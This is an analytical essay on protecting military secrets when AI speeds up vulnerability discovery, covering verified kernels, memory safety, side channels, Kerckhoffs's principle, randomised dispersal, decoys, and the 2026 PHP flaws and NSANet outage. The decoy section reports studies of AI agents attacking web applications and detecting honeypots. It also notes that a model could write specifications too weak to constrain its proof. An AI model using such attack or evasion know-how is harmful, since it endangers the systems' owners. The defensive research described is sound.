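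Before the helicopter was rebuilt, red teams had been able to take control of it. In 2015 DARPA gave a red team six weeks to try to take over the rebuilt version. DARPA let the team start inside the partition that handled the camera, which is further than an outsider could expect to get. Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who started HACMS, reported that the team could not break out of the partition or disrupt the helicopter's flight.

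This is a much better test than one in which attackers start outside and may never get in. Still, the attackers were people with six weeks, and a state with current AI systems could search for far longer. The trial also mainly tested whether attackers could take control. A spy can steal a secret without controlling the helicopter, and a partition that can't send commands to its neighbours may still be able to learn something about what they are doing.

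### AI that writes proofs

The main obstacle to proving more software correct has been labour. At the $20,000 a month that Generous and colleagues assume for an expert, the 25 person-years of work on seL4 would cost $6 million, or about $800 per verified line. Verifying a system with 10 million lines would cost $8 billion at that rate, even if difficulty grew only in proportion to size.

But proofs are ideal for the method Generous and colleagues recommend, which is to make many attempts that each take little compute. Isabelle can check a proposed proof automatically, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts and nobody has to trust it. The defender can work in private for as long as the computing budget lasts. If AI makes both exploits and proofs easier to find, the defender gains more from each success than the attacker does, because one proof rules out every attack of the kind it covers.

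*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could write programs together with proofs of their correctness. The benchmark contains more than 12,000 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the reasoning. Most of these tasks are small, whereas a kernel is hard to verify largely because its parts depend on one another. However, models newer than those tested in 2025 would probably do better.

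In a 2026 study, a small model called AutoReal-Prover proved about 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 proof, compared with about 27% in earlier attempts. People had already decided which theorems were needed and how they fitted together, so the test left out some of the hardest work. If AI had written half of the seL4 proof, and that half was as hard as the rest, it would have saved about six of the twelve person-years spent verifying the kernel. The real saving could be smaller, because models tend to prove the easier theorems first.

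Automation also moves the risk to the specification. A model asked for a program, a specification and a proof might write a specification so weak that almost any program satisfies it, and Isabelle would accept the proof. Someone who understands what the program is for still has to read the specification. That is much less work than reading the program or a proof 27 times as long, but it requires judgement about what an enemy might do.

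### Leaving less to defend

Most software will not have a complete proof soon, so engineers also try to introduce fewer flaws. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, stop a program from reading or writing memory it should not access. C and C++ leave that to the programmer. A common mistake in those languages is "use after free", in which a program frees a piece of memory and later uses it as if it still held the old data. An attacker who puts something else there in the meantime may be able to take control of the program. Of the first 21 flaws on Mozilla's list for Firefox 158, ten were use-after-free errors, and most of the others were also memory errors.

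Google reported that memory-safety mistakes fell from 76% of the security flaws in Android in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its programmers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code as it was. Mozilla also uses a memory-safe language, Rust, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only certain classes of flaw, though very common ones. Rust doesn't, for example, stop a program with a badly written access rule from giving a file to the wrong person.

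Another method is to reduce the amount of code that the secret depends on, which engineers call the trusted core. Suppose programmers leave one usable flaw in every 10,000 lines. A system of 10 million lines then has about 1,000 flaws. A memory-safe language that prevents seven in ten of them leaves about 300. If the designers can also arrange for only 10,000 lines to handle the secret or control access to it, those lines will contain an average of 0.3 flaws, and a program of that size is small enough to verify. Flaws elsewhere can still disrupt the system, but they no longer lead directly to the secret.

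The most serious practical objection to this argument is that most military software was not built this way. A model can search an old system immediately, while replacing that system may take a decade. Rob Lee of Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, told Help Net Security that in one test, OpenAI's models had almost no information about a mock power plant but found two zero-days in the engineering software that manages its protective relays, the devices that cut the current when there is an electrical fault.

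As a partial remedy, HACMS suggests running old software unchanged inside a partition enforced by a verified kernel. An intruder who takes over the old program then can't reach anything outside its partition. This works well for a camera on a helicopter but is less useful for an old program that holds the war plans, since the intruder is then already in the same partition as the secret. The plans would have to move to new software, so a state needs to choose which secrets are worth that expense.

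### Correct programs on leaky processors

A program can meet its specification and still reveal a secret through a side channel, an unintended signal such as the time it takes to finish. The best-known example is Spectre, a group of attacks published in January 2018 that affected processors in most of the world's computers.

Modern processors avoid waiting by predicting what a program will do next. Suppose a program checks whether a requested position lies inside a list before it reads the item there. While the check is still running, the processor predicts that it will pass and reads the item. An attacker can request a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, so the program never receives the secret.

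However, the processor may already have used the secret byte to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next. A copy of the data from that place is then in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest read reveals the byte's value.

Nothing in the program was wrong, and a proof that left out timing would not have revealed the problem. Browser makers had to respond because a web page could attempt such an attack on its visitors. Mozilla's *Security Articles* records that at the start of 2018 Mozilla effectively disabled precise timers and shared memory, which a page could use to build a clock. Mozilla later restored shared memory with new protections.

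The proof that seL4 keeps one program's data from another covers storage inside the kernel but not timing channels, which engineers have to examine by experiment. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on "time protection", a set of mechanisms meant to stop one program from learning about another through timing. The group has tested the mechanisms and is working to prove them correct. It is also building a more precise model of how processors manage memory.

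Side channels are often slow, which protects large secrets better than small ones. A channel that leaks one bit per second would take about 2,500 years to leak ten gigabytes of intelligence reports. It would leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes, and anyone who has the encrypted files may then be able to read all of those reports. A system that holds both should therefore protect the key far more strictly, for instance on a separate device that runs no other programs.

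### A superhuman attacker and a correct proof

If the proof of seL4 is valid and its assumptions hold, no attacker, however capable, can find an input that makes the kernel break its specification, because no such input exists. The proof therefore doesn't have to be repeated when attackers improve. Firefox's protection is different, because a browser that has survived every search so far may still have a flaw that a better model will find, so each new generation of AI tests it again.

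A superhuman attacker would therefore study the assumptions. It might find a new side channel, since processors had been guessing in this way for decades before researchers discovered Spectre. It might make the hardware misbehave, as in the Rowhammer attack, where a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change without any instruction writing to them. It could also look for something harmful that the specification permits, or for a mistake in Isabelle that let a false proof through. This last approach offers few opportunities, because a small core of Isabelle checks each step, and other people can write separate programs to recheck the proof.

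Each assumption can fail, and nobody can calculate how likely a superhuman system would be to find a way to make one fail. But engineers can list the assumptions, which they can't do for the unknown flaws in ten million lines of unverified code. They can remove some, as Klein and colleagues did with the assumption about the compiler, and test others on the machine itself. For the dispersal plan, a designer might use a simple processor without speculative execution, run nothing else on it, and allow very little data to leave. An attacker would then have to defeat that machine or persuade one of the 200 people who know the plan to reveal it.

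## The view that states should depend less on secrecy

A state could also arrange its forces so that an enemy would gain little by persuading one of those 200 people to talk. People who favour this approach assume that some secrets will get out, whether through an AI intrusion, a spy or a careless officer. They want states to keep few secrets, keep most of them only briefly, and choose plans that still work after an enemy has read them. This shortens L, the time a secret has to hold, whereas better software lengthens T, the time an adversary needs to learn it.

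The idea is much older than AI. It started as a rule for designing ciphers, and an American commission and a legal scholar later made related arguments about government secrets.

### The method and the key

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs considered what kind of cipher would suit an army. Two people exchanging letters can use almost any method and drop it once someone works it out, but an army can't easily change its method during a war, and many officers have to carry the equipment it requires. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake the towns of Mequinenza and Lerida.

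In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs required that a cipher system should not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. By the system he meant the tables, code books and machines that everyone needs to send messages. Only the key has to stay secret. The key is a short piece of information, such as a word or a number, that selects one of the many ways of running the system. Officers should be able to remember it without notes and change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs condemned the code dictionary the French army used at the time because any battle might put a copy in enemy hands.

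Some experts thought this was too strict. They argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, especially if the army can change its keys. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has worked out a key from one message, they can immediately read every later message in that key. He agreed that an army must be able to change its keys, but called this a deceptive advantage, because nobody should count on keys being changed reliably throughout a long campaign.

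Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, extends the rule to other kinds of security, arguing that a system is sturdier the fewer secrets it depends on. The chance of a leak grows with the number of secrets. If ten independent secrets each have a 5% chance of leaking in a year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does.

The rule is harder to apply outside cryptography. A cipher's designer can put everything that has to stay secret into one key. Schneier's counterexample is airline security, which depends on dozens of separate secrets that nobody can reduce to a key, such as the design of the cockpit door and the settings of the bomb detectors. Military secrecy is more like airline security than like a cipher, but parts of what an army does can follow the rule. Schneier observes that the exact positions of land mines belong to the key, while the method for choosing them needs less protection.

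### Fewer secrets, for less time

In the 1990s Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, the second commission on the subject set up by statute. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired it, and it reported in 1997. His foreword gives the commission's central judgement as "unless secrecy is reduced, it cannot be protected".

The argument is that officials who handle huge numbers of classified papers, many of them harmless, stop taking the label seriously. Senior officials also leak documents to win policy disputes, which teaches everyone below them that the rules are optional. According to the commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, American officials made an estimated 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995, and government vaults held more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old that were still classified.

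The commission estimated that protecting secrets also cost government and industry over $5.6 billion in 1995, not counting the CIA. That is about $1,600 for each new classification decision that year, and the money also had to protect everything classified earlier. On the same budget, a government with a tenth as many secrets could spend ten times as much on each.

The commission proposed that officials ask how long each secret needs to last, which might be a day, a year or a generation. Classification would end after ten years unless the agency certified that the information still needed protection. After 30 years everything would become public unless an agency could show that release would harm a person or a current government activity. The commission still insisted on strict protection for the names of informants, methods of intercepting signals, and information that could help terrorists.

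AI gives this argument another basis. A thief who copied a huge archive used to need a large staff to find the few documents that mattered, so the harmless papers unintentionally helped hide the important ones. An AI system can read the whole archive. Over-classification therefore loses much of that benefit while its drawbacks remain, and a large archive also gives the system more material from which to infer what is missing.

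The government mostly ignored the commission's advice. Tom Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents, told Congress in 2016 that most of the recommendations were never carried out (Unredacted). Hathaway (2021) finds in *Secrecy's End* that the American system of secrecy is larger and more entrenched than ever.

Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on a White House review of American surveillance, argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that secrets that might once have lasted 25 or 50 years were increasingly likely to leak. In a preview for Just Security, he asked readers to imagine that important secrets often come out within months or a few years.

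Swire gives three reasons. First, computing makes it easier to copy and publish files and to piece together a secret operation from small clues. Second, intelligence agencies need technical staff, many of whom dislike secrecy. Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, and nobody Swire met in the intelligence agencies called him a whistleblower. A leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that over 90% of its employees would. Third, agencies that once listened to Soviet radio from outside the country now break into the same kinds of computers and phones that ordinary people use, and the devices' owners may notice.

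A half-life is the time in which half of a group of secrets will have leaked. If the rate of leaking is constant, the chance that a secret with half-life h survives for time t is 2^(−t/h). A secret with a half-life of 25 years has an even chance of lasting 25 years. With a half-life of five years, that chance falls to about 3%, but a secret that only has to last two days still has a 99.9% chance. The formula fails when an enemy already has access to a network, because the enemy can read new secrets as soon as someone types them.

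Swire wants officials to apply a "front-page test", asking before an operation how it would look if newspapers reported it. That suits surveillance programmes, which public anger can end. But a war plan may be useless once the enemy has read it, even if the public would approve of it. A better test for war plans would be to give the whole plan to a red team and see whether the forces still survive.

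### Secrets that can be replaced

The argument depends on whether a state can replace a secret after it leaks. Schneier, in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, points out that cryptographic keys are short and easy to send and change, while most other secrets, once lost, are lost forever. After a leak, a navy can also issue new radio call signs or choose a different patrol route.

The owner of a leaked weapon design, by contrast, can build another weapon only at great cost and over many years, and can't make the enemy forget the physics. Leaking an agent's name is worse still because it can get the agent killed, as happened after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed his agency's sources to Moscow. The commission also warned that losing one source may discourage others. A known weakness in a ship is an intermediate case. If a submarine is unusually noisy at one speed, its captain can avoid that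 speed immediately, but removing the noise may require a long refit.

A leak does more harm the longer the enemy can use what it has learned. The enemy can use it until the state notices the leak and replaces the secret. If the leak goes unnoticed, that can be a very long time, even when replacing the secret takes only a few minutes. Replacing secrets on a schedule avoids this problem because the state doesn't have to notice the leak. If an army changes its encryption keys every day, a stolen key gives access to new messages for at most a day, provided the thief can't steal the next key in the same way. But a new key doesn't protect old messages that the enemy has recorded and can read with the old key, and the state may not be able to replace the information in them.

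### Drawing the plan on the day

The missile brigade's dispersal plan contains both kinds of secret. Suppose the brigade has 20 trucks and the plan assigns each one a hiding place for the first day of a crisis. An enemy who steals the plan a year earlier can destroy every truck with 20 accurate missiles.

Now suppose the brigade surveys 400 hiding places and, when the order to scatter arrives, sends each truck to one drawn at random. Until the draw, no file or person can reveal where the trucks will go. An enemy with the complete list and 40 missiles can hit a tenth of the places, and would destroy two trucks on average. The list is like Kerckhoffs's system, which an enemy can know without learning the key, in this case the result of the draw.

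A truck has far fewer possible hiding places than a good cipher has keys. A computer could try 400 keys almost instantly, but each wrong guess about a truck's location uses up a missile. Hiding the trucks also gives only partial protection, because an enemy who guesses two hiding places destroys two trucks, whereas someone who guesses most of a good cipher's key still can't read the message.

If 20 crews each picked independently from all 400 places, there would be a 38% chance that at least two crews chose the same one. Giving each crew its own 20 places to draw from prevents this without changing the enemy's odds. The crews also need dice or some other unpredictable source, because people who try to choose at random tend to favour certain places, such as one near a stream. They draw again every two days. Headquarters can broadcast its orders to all the trucks at once, so it doesn't need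 a list of their positions.

A state can include routes, departure times, call signs and the choice of fuel depot in the draw, but not the range of the missiles, the time they take to launch, the bridges too weak to carry a truck or the decision to go to war. Fixed facts like these also limit which places the draw can include. If the trucks can reach only 60 of the 400 places before the first strike, 40 missiles would be expected to destroy 13 trucks. The protection depends on how many places the trucks can use, which an enemy can work out from a road map.

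To do this, the brigade has to survey 400 places instead of 20, and its crews can't rehearse the journey they will actually make. They still have to hide from cameras on the road.

### False plans and decoy files

A state can also plant false records for a thief to find. A decoy file can mislead an enemy into preparing for the wrong attack. It can also serve as an alarm, since nobody has an honest reason to open it. Security engineers do the same on computers with honeypots, which are fake systems, and honeytokens, which are fake passwords or keys whose use reveals an intruder. Such alarms shorten D, the time before the owner notices a leak.

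Researchers have recently tested these traps on AI agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky on traps that exploit AI agents' biases and limited memory. The paper also reports that AgentTrap, which puts fake entrances beside the real one, reduced the success rate of attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. The real entrance stayed open, so the defence worked only when the attacker preferred a fake one.

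Roh and colleagues' own defence diverts attackers to an isolated copy of the web application. Before an attack, AI agents read the application's source code and plan fake pages, fake passwords and other lures. During the attack, a simple program watches each visitor. If a visitor touches a lure, or sends an attack to a part of the application that the agents marked as risky, the program sends all of that visitor's later requests to the copy.

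They tested the defence on 40 web applications with real flaws. It reduced the number that the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 compromised from 26 to five. For ARTEX, an attack program that real intruders have used, the number fell from 20 to none, although nine of the 40 defended tasks produced no valid run. On 20 more applications that weren't used to design the defence, the number ARTEX compromised fell from 15 to none. In about half of the valid defended runs, ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy while the real application stayed safe.

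Roh and colleagues also planted fake secrets in the experiment and measured whether the attackers took them as genuine. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks. In five of those tasks, its report correctly called another item a decoy. Once, it recognized that a leaked password was fake because the login failed, but then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Opus never submitted a fake secret in 80 defended runs.

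Most of the protection therefore came from moving the attacker to another system, which worked even if the attacker didn't believe the fakes. Roh and colleagues ran each task only once per configuration and did not compare their defence with simply blocking suspicious visitors. The program also recognised each attacker reliably, which would be harder if an attacker kept changing identity.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that did compare a trap with an ordinary repair. Ghifiardi built a mock database with a page that leaked a real access key, and gave a small AI model 20 attempts under each of three conditions. The model stole the records every time when the leak was in place, but never when the leaking page was removed. When Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a fake one that set off an alarm, the model again stole nothing, and the alarm led to it being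 shut out in 19 of 20 attempts. The trap detected the attacker but prevented no more theft than the repair. In an earlier trial, a different small model ignored decoys placed beside the real leak and reached the records in six requests.

This suggests that the missile brigade should put a false plan where a thief would expect the real one. It would then have to keep the real plan somewhere else or put off making it.

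### When the owner or the thief reads the fakes

False records can mislead their owners. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched and used the fake key that looked leaked, and lost its access. A staff officer in a hurry could make the same mistake with a false dispersal plan, and so could an AI tool that searches a classified archive and treats every document as true.

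The owner could keep a list of the fakes, but a thief who stole the list could discard them all. A better method is to attach a random-looking code to each file. Genuine files carry valid codes, fakes carry random ones, and only someone with a secret key can tell which are valid. The owner then relies on a key that can be replaced, as Kerckhoffs recommended, instead of a list. But officers need computers that can check the codes, and an intruder who controls one can use it to find the real plan.

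A capable adversary might be able to tell real plans from fakes without the key. ARTEX flagged a page as suspicious because it returned the same secret for every request, even one that should have failed. A state could compare a stolen plan with satellite photographs, fuel deliveries and road widths to check whether it is real. If an archive contains one real plan and nine fakes, a thief who can't tell them apart has a 10% chance of choosing the real one. If the thief can recognise each fake nine times in ten and never rejects the real plan, the chance rises to about 65%.

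AI attackers will probably get better at spotting fakes. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that the attack programs they examined had no explicit way to tell whether a service was genuine, but Roh and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the right instructions can make an agent good at spotting honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) adds that developers increasingly train models to resist the hidden instructions that some earlier traps relied on. Choosing a plan at random holds up better against a very capable AI than hiding the true plan among fakes, because before the draw there is no true plan to recognise.

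### Secrets that have no replacement

States will still have some secrets they can't replace or do without. Proponents of this view usually reply that states should keep very few of these and use the resources this frees to protect them. A state can also limit the damage if one leaks, for example by relying on several agents who don't know each other, or by building more than one kind of force so that a single leaked weakness doesn't expose all of its forces.

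These replies don't work for all technical knowledge. If a nuclear weapon design leaks, its owner's weapons work as well as before. The harm is that someone else can now build one. No random draw or resilient plan prevents that, so a state has to keep the design secret or control the materials needed to build the weapon.

Openness can also help attackers who are much weaker than an advanced AI adversary. Schneier (2003), in *Internet Shield*, describes a weakness in master-key locks that let someone with the key to one office make a key to the whole building. Locksmiths had known about it for over a century before a researcher published it, and critics worried that publication would help burglars. Publishing a full list of the brigade's hiding places might likewise be very useful to a small group of saboteurs, even if a major power could work out most of the list itself.

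However, a state can depend less on secrecy without publishing anything. Petitcolas notes that Kerckhoffs's rule requires designers to treat the method as public, but doesn't require them to publish it. Kerckhoffs wanted army schools to teach the cipher openly, and cryptographers have since benefited greatly from publishing their methods, because other experts find the mistakes. Schneier argued in 2002 that governments should keep missile guidance classified, because publishing it would help potential enemies and there is no comparable community of outsiders who would benefit. The brigade can likewise keep its list of hiding places secret, as long as its trucks would survive if the list got out.

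## Whether flaws are repaired before they are exploited

The missile brigade would need its dice less if the army could repair flaws in its computers before an enemy exploited them. People who no longer trust any secret on a computer expect the enemy to exploit the flaws first, while people who trust well-built systems expect the army to repair them in time. The June 2026 exercise doesn't show which group is right, because officials described how fast Mythos found flaws in classified systems but not how fast anyone repaired them.

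### What each side has to do

To remove a flaw, someone has to find it, confirm it is real, write a patch, test that the patch doesn't break anything else, and install it on every computer that runs the program. An attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit, and deliver it to one unpatched computer. It doesn't matter to the attacker whether the exploit breaks other software.

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws the most. It also helps confirm them, but somebody still has to judge the result. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the small group of volunteers and contractors who do this for PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. One of them reads every report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) reports that between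 July and October the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helped sort the reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

A patch for a single mistaken line may take minutes to write, but a flaw in the program's design may force programmers to choose between a repair that slows everything down and one that breaks other people's software. Each organisation then needs time to test the patch, because its own programs may depend on the behaviour that the patch changes. AI can help write and test patches, but it can't authorise a military command to shut down its network for a night to install them.

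Old machines are often the slowest to repair. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reported that 73% of PHP installations online ran unsupported versions. The PHP project no longer wrote patches for those versions, so their owners could not simply install an official one.

### Twenty flaws

Suppose the army has closed 95% of the exploitable flaws in the brigade's network, and an enemy knows of 20 flaws drawn independently from the original set. The chance that the army has closed all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one still works. To be 95% sure of having closed all 20, the army would need to close about 99.7% of the flaws in the network.

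The result changes if both sides search with similar models. Suppose the army's model also found 18 of the 20 flaws the enemy found, and the army has repaired those 18. Only the other two are still independent draws, so the chance that the army has repaired all 20 rises to 0.95², or about 90%.

A better enemy model has the opposite effect. If five of the 20 flaws are of a kind the army's model is poor at recognising, and the army has closed only half of that kind but 95% of the others, the chance that all 20 are closed falls to 0.95¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 1.4%. The percentage of flaws closed is therefore a poor guide unless the army also knows how likely the enemy is to find the ones that remain.

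### Zero-days before AI

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret, and measured how often outsiders found the same flaws. It was done before AI could do much of the searching. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. A quarter stayed hidden for less than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock.

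At that rate, an enemy with 20 zero-days would still have about 19 after a year, with a 31% chance of having all 20. A stock of flaws was therefore worth keeping, and a defender who searched hard would mostly find different flaws from the ones the enemy was keeping. The group's exploit writers took a median of only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

*Taking Stock*, a study by Herr, Schneier and Morris from the same year, found much more overlap. It examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other software and estimated that different people independently found 15 to 20% of them at least twice within a year. Differences between the two samples probably explain much of the gap. The RAND group kept flaws that were worth hiding, whereas public bug reports include many that are easy to notice. Rediscovery protects a network only if the second finder reports the flaw and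 somebody repairs it.

Attackers have since become faster at using patches. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the programmers changed. The security company Mandiant reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a patch to the first exploitation it could identify fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023, which leaves little time to test a patch on a weapons network.

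Nobody has yet published a comparable figure for rediscovery when both sides use advanced AI. In one case, involving the PHP flaws of 2026, two searches found the same problem on the same day.

### Two flaws in PHP

A PHP server limits the memory each visitor's request can use. If a request reaches the limit, PHP abandons it and cleans up. But if that happens while PHP is building a piece of internal data, the half-built data stays behind and the cleanup treats it as complete. An attacker who controls the leftover bytes can corrupt the server's memory and make the server run the attacker's instructions, without a password. In the second, similar flaw, an error can leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, and a later request may use whatever is there now.

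A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time. The team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, creating a new way to crash servers or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. Because the team decided by consensus, work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

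In July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Twelve days later, on 11 August, it reported a way to take over a server through a flaw in PHP. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The PHP Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent, but both searches had a connection to OpenAI, so they were less separate than a defender's and an enemy's would be. The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but its account credits the working attack to the later audits.

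Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro for *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that Calif's researchers used an AI model in the discovery, but that a person decided where to look.

The patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after the reports. From 11 August the repair was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. If a foreign service had also found the flaw on 11 August and taken RAND's median of 22 days to write an exploit, it would have had seven weeks to use the exploit before the patches came out.

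### The last two days

The flaws stayed secret until just before the planned release. *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, gives the timeline (all times are UTC). On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online, without technical details. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. At about 20:00, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack and then deleted it, but copies spread. Fastly saw the first scanning tool named after the flaws at 03:59 the next morning. At 07:41, Chainguard, a company that distributes software, published images that already contained the fix. By the official release at 14:00, more than 100 internet addresses had used scanning tools named after the flaws.

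It is less clear whether anyone attacked before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that Amazon had recorded attempts on decoy servers on 17 October but could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Chainguard's chief executive gave reports of exploits as his reason for publishing early, but Barnes (2026) argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not hold up. According to Scribner (2026) in *Black October*, OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The 17 October attempts are consistent with that claim, because they came more than two months after the private reports, and somebody may have leaked the details by then.

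The NSA (2026) advised organisations to take a system offline if they could not update it immediately. The FBI and CISA (the American civilian cybersecurity agency) gave similar advice. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) reported that governments and companies worked through the night. Some sites stayed down because their owners were waiting for a patch for their software or still had to test it. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its guidance.

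Installation of the patch then slowed. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that a week after the release, the scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services on a fixed version and 32.5 million on a vulnerable one. Another 60 million did not show their version. Censys warned that some Linux distributions repair PHP without changing its version number, so the true share of repaired services may have been higher. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the patch on 19 November, the day the PHP team released another 18 security fixes.

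So far the harm appears small compared with the number of attacks. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded 209,276 attempts on the company's sensors by 28 October and only two successes, both from one attacker, a week after the patch. An attacker had to hit the memory limit at a precise moment and, according to Tom's Hardware, know the exact version and build of PHP. About three weeks after the release, Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet.

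Those counts mostly describe attackers who scan the whole internet and are easy to detect. A spy who wants one war plan would try to avoid decoy servers. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. Installing the patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier. By 19 November, Cybernews had reported that suspected China-linked hackers had used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government.

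### The NSA's network goes down

PHP also runs internal tools and private websites, so the flaws also affected networks with no connection to the internet. On 17 November, NSANet, which NSA employees use to share classified information, went offline. The agency described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its critical functions still worked. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patches for PHP had caused some systems "to not come back up" as expected, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

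Accounts of how long the network was down differ:

- On Tuesday the agency told staff to stagger their arrivals, then to return to normal, and by that night told most of them to stay away. Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage* takes this sequence from CNN.
- On Wednesday two sources told CBS News that NSANet was running again. Arrivals remained staggered because officials feared that the system could not handle everyone signing on at once.
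- On Thursday NBC's sources said that the network was down for a third day, while Fox News' sources said "at least partially down". Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026) relays both.
- On Friday morning a recorded message for staff announced "normal conditions, with exceptions". Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, counted three days of disruption, while a Turkish account of CNN's reporting, *ABD basını NSA'nın gizli ağı NSANet'teki kesintinin giderildiğini öne sürdü*, gave about four.

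These accounts are compatible if the network came back in parts. A former senior NSA official told CNN that NSANet is a "network of networks", so one office could work while another could not. Some employees came in when the agency called them and went home without managing to log in, which suggests that at least one restart failed. The disruption therefore lasted from Tuesday until some time between Thursday and Friday morning, which is three days, or four counting Friday. Nobody has published whether the whole network was ever down at once, or for how long.

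Clayton and the anonymous sources who spoke to several news organisations said that the failure was not a cyberattack. Officials might want to hide a successful attack, so their denial is not conclusive. But an old system failing to restart after an urgent patch is a common problem, and there is no public evidence of an intruder or of any secrets lost by the agency.

The timing matters more for the race between repair and exploitation. Clayton placed the PHP update about ten days before the outage, but the patches had come out 27 days earlier. The agency may have repaired other systems in the meantime, and one person told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that NSANet had been unstable for weeks. The agency had told everyone else to patch or disconnect, yet it was apparently still patching its own classified network almost four weeks later, and the work kept many of its staff off that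 network for several days. A commander who had seen this might reasonably hesitate to install an urgent patch on the missile brigade's network during a crisis.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Researchers disagree about which side gains when both get better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that more investment by both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. When both sides search only a little for flaws, they find different ones, and the attacker can use those the defender missed. Once both search very thoroughly, the defender has already found nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

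Lohn and Jackson (2022) reached a less hopeful result using mathematical models in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found that better discovery of flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and that automating exploits helps attackers more than automating patches helps defenders. But they also found that installing patches faster could matter more than either.

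A simple model shows how both conclusions can be right. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share p of them, and the owner installs a share r of the resulting fixes in time. The attacker then has 100p(1 − rp) usable flaws.

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if the owner installs every fix | Usable flaws if the owner installs half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
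| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

If the owner installs every fix, better searching by both sides eventually eliminates the attacker's supply of flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expect, but if the owner installs half of the fixes or fewer, better searching always helps the attacker. If both sides use the same model and find the same flaws, the formula becomes 100p(1 − r), and the attacker can use only the flaws whose fixes the owner hasn't installed.

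By this measure, repairs on the public internet were too slow, because more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the patch four weeks after the PHP release. An army may do better because it has fewer machines and can order people to update them, but it also has old equipment and networks that it can't easily switch off.

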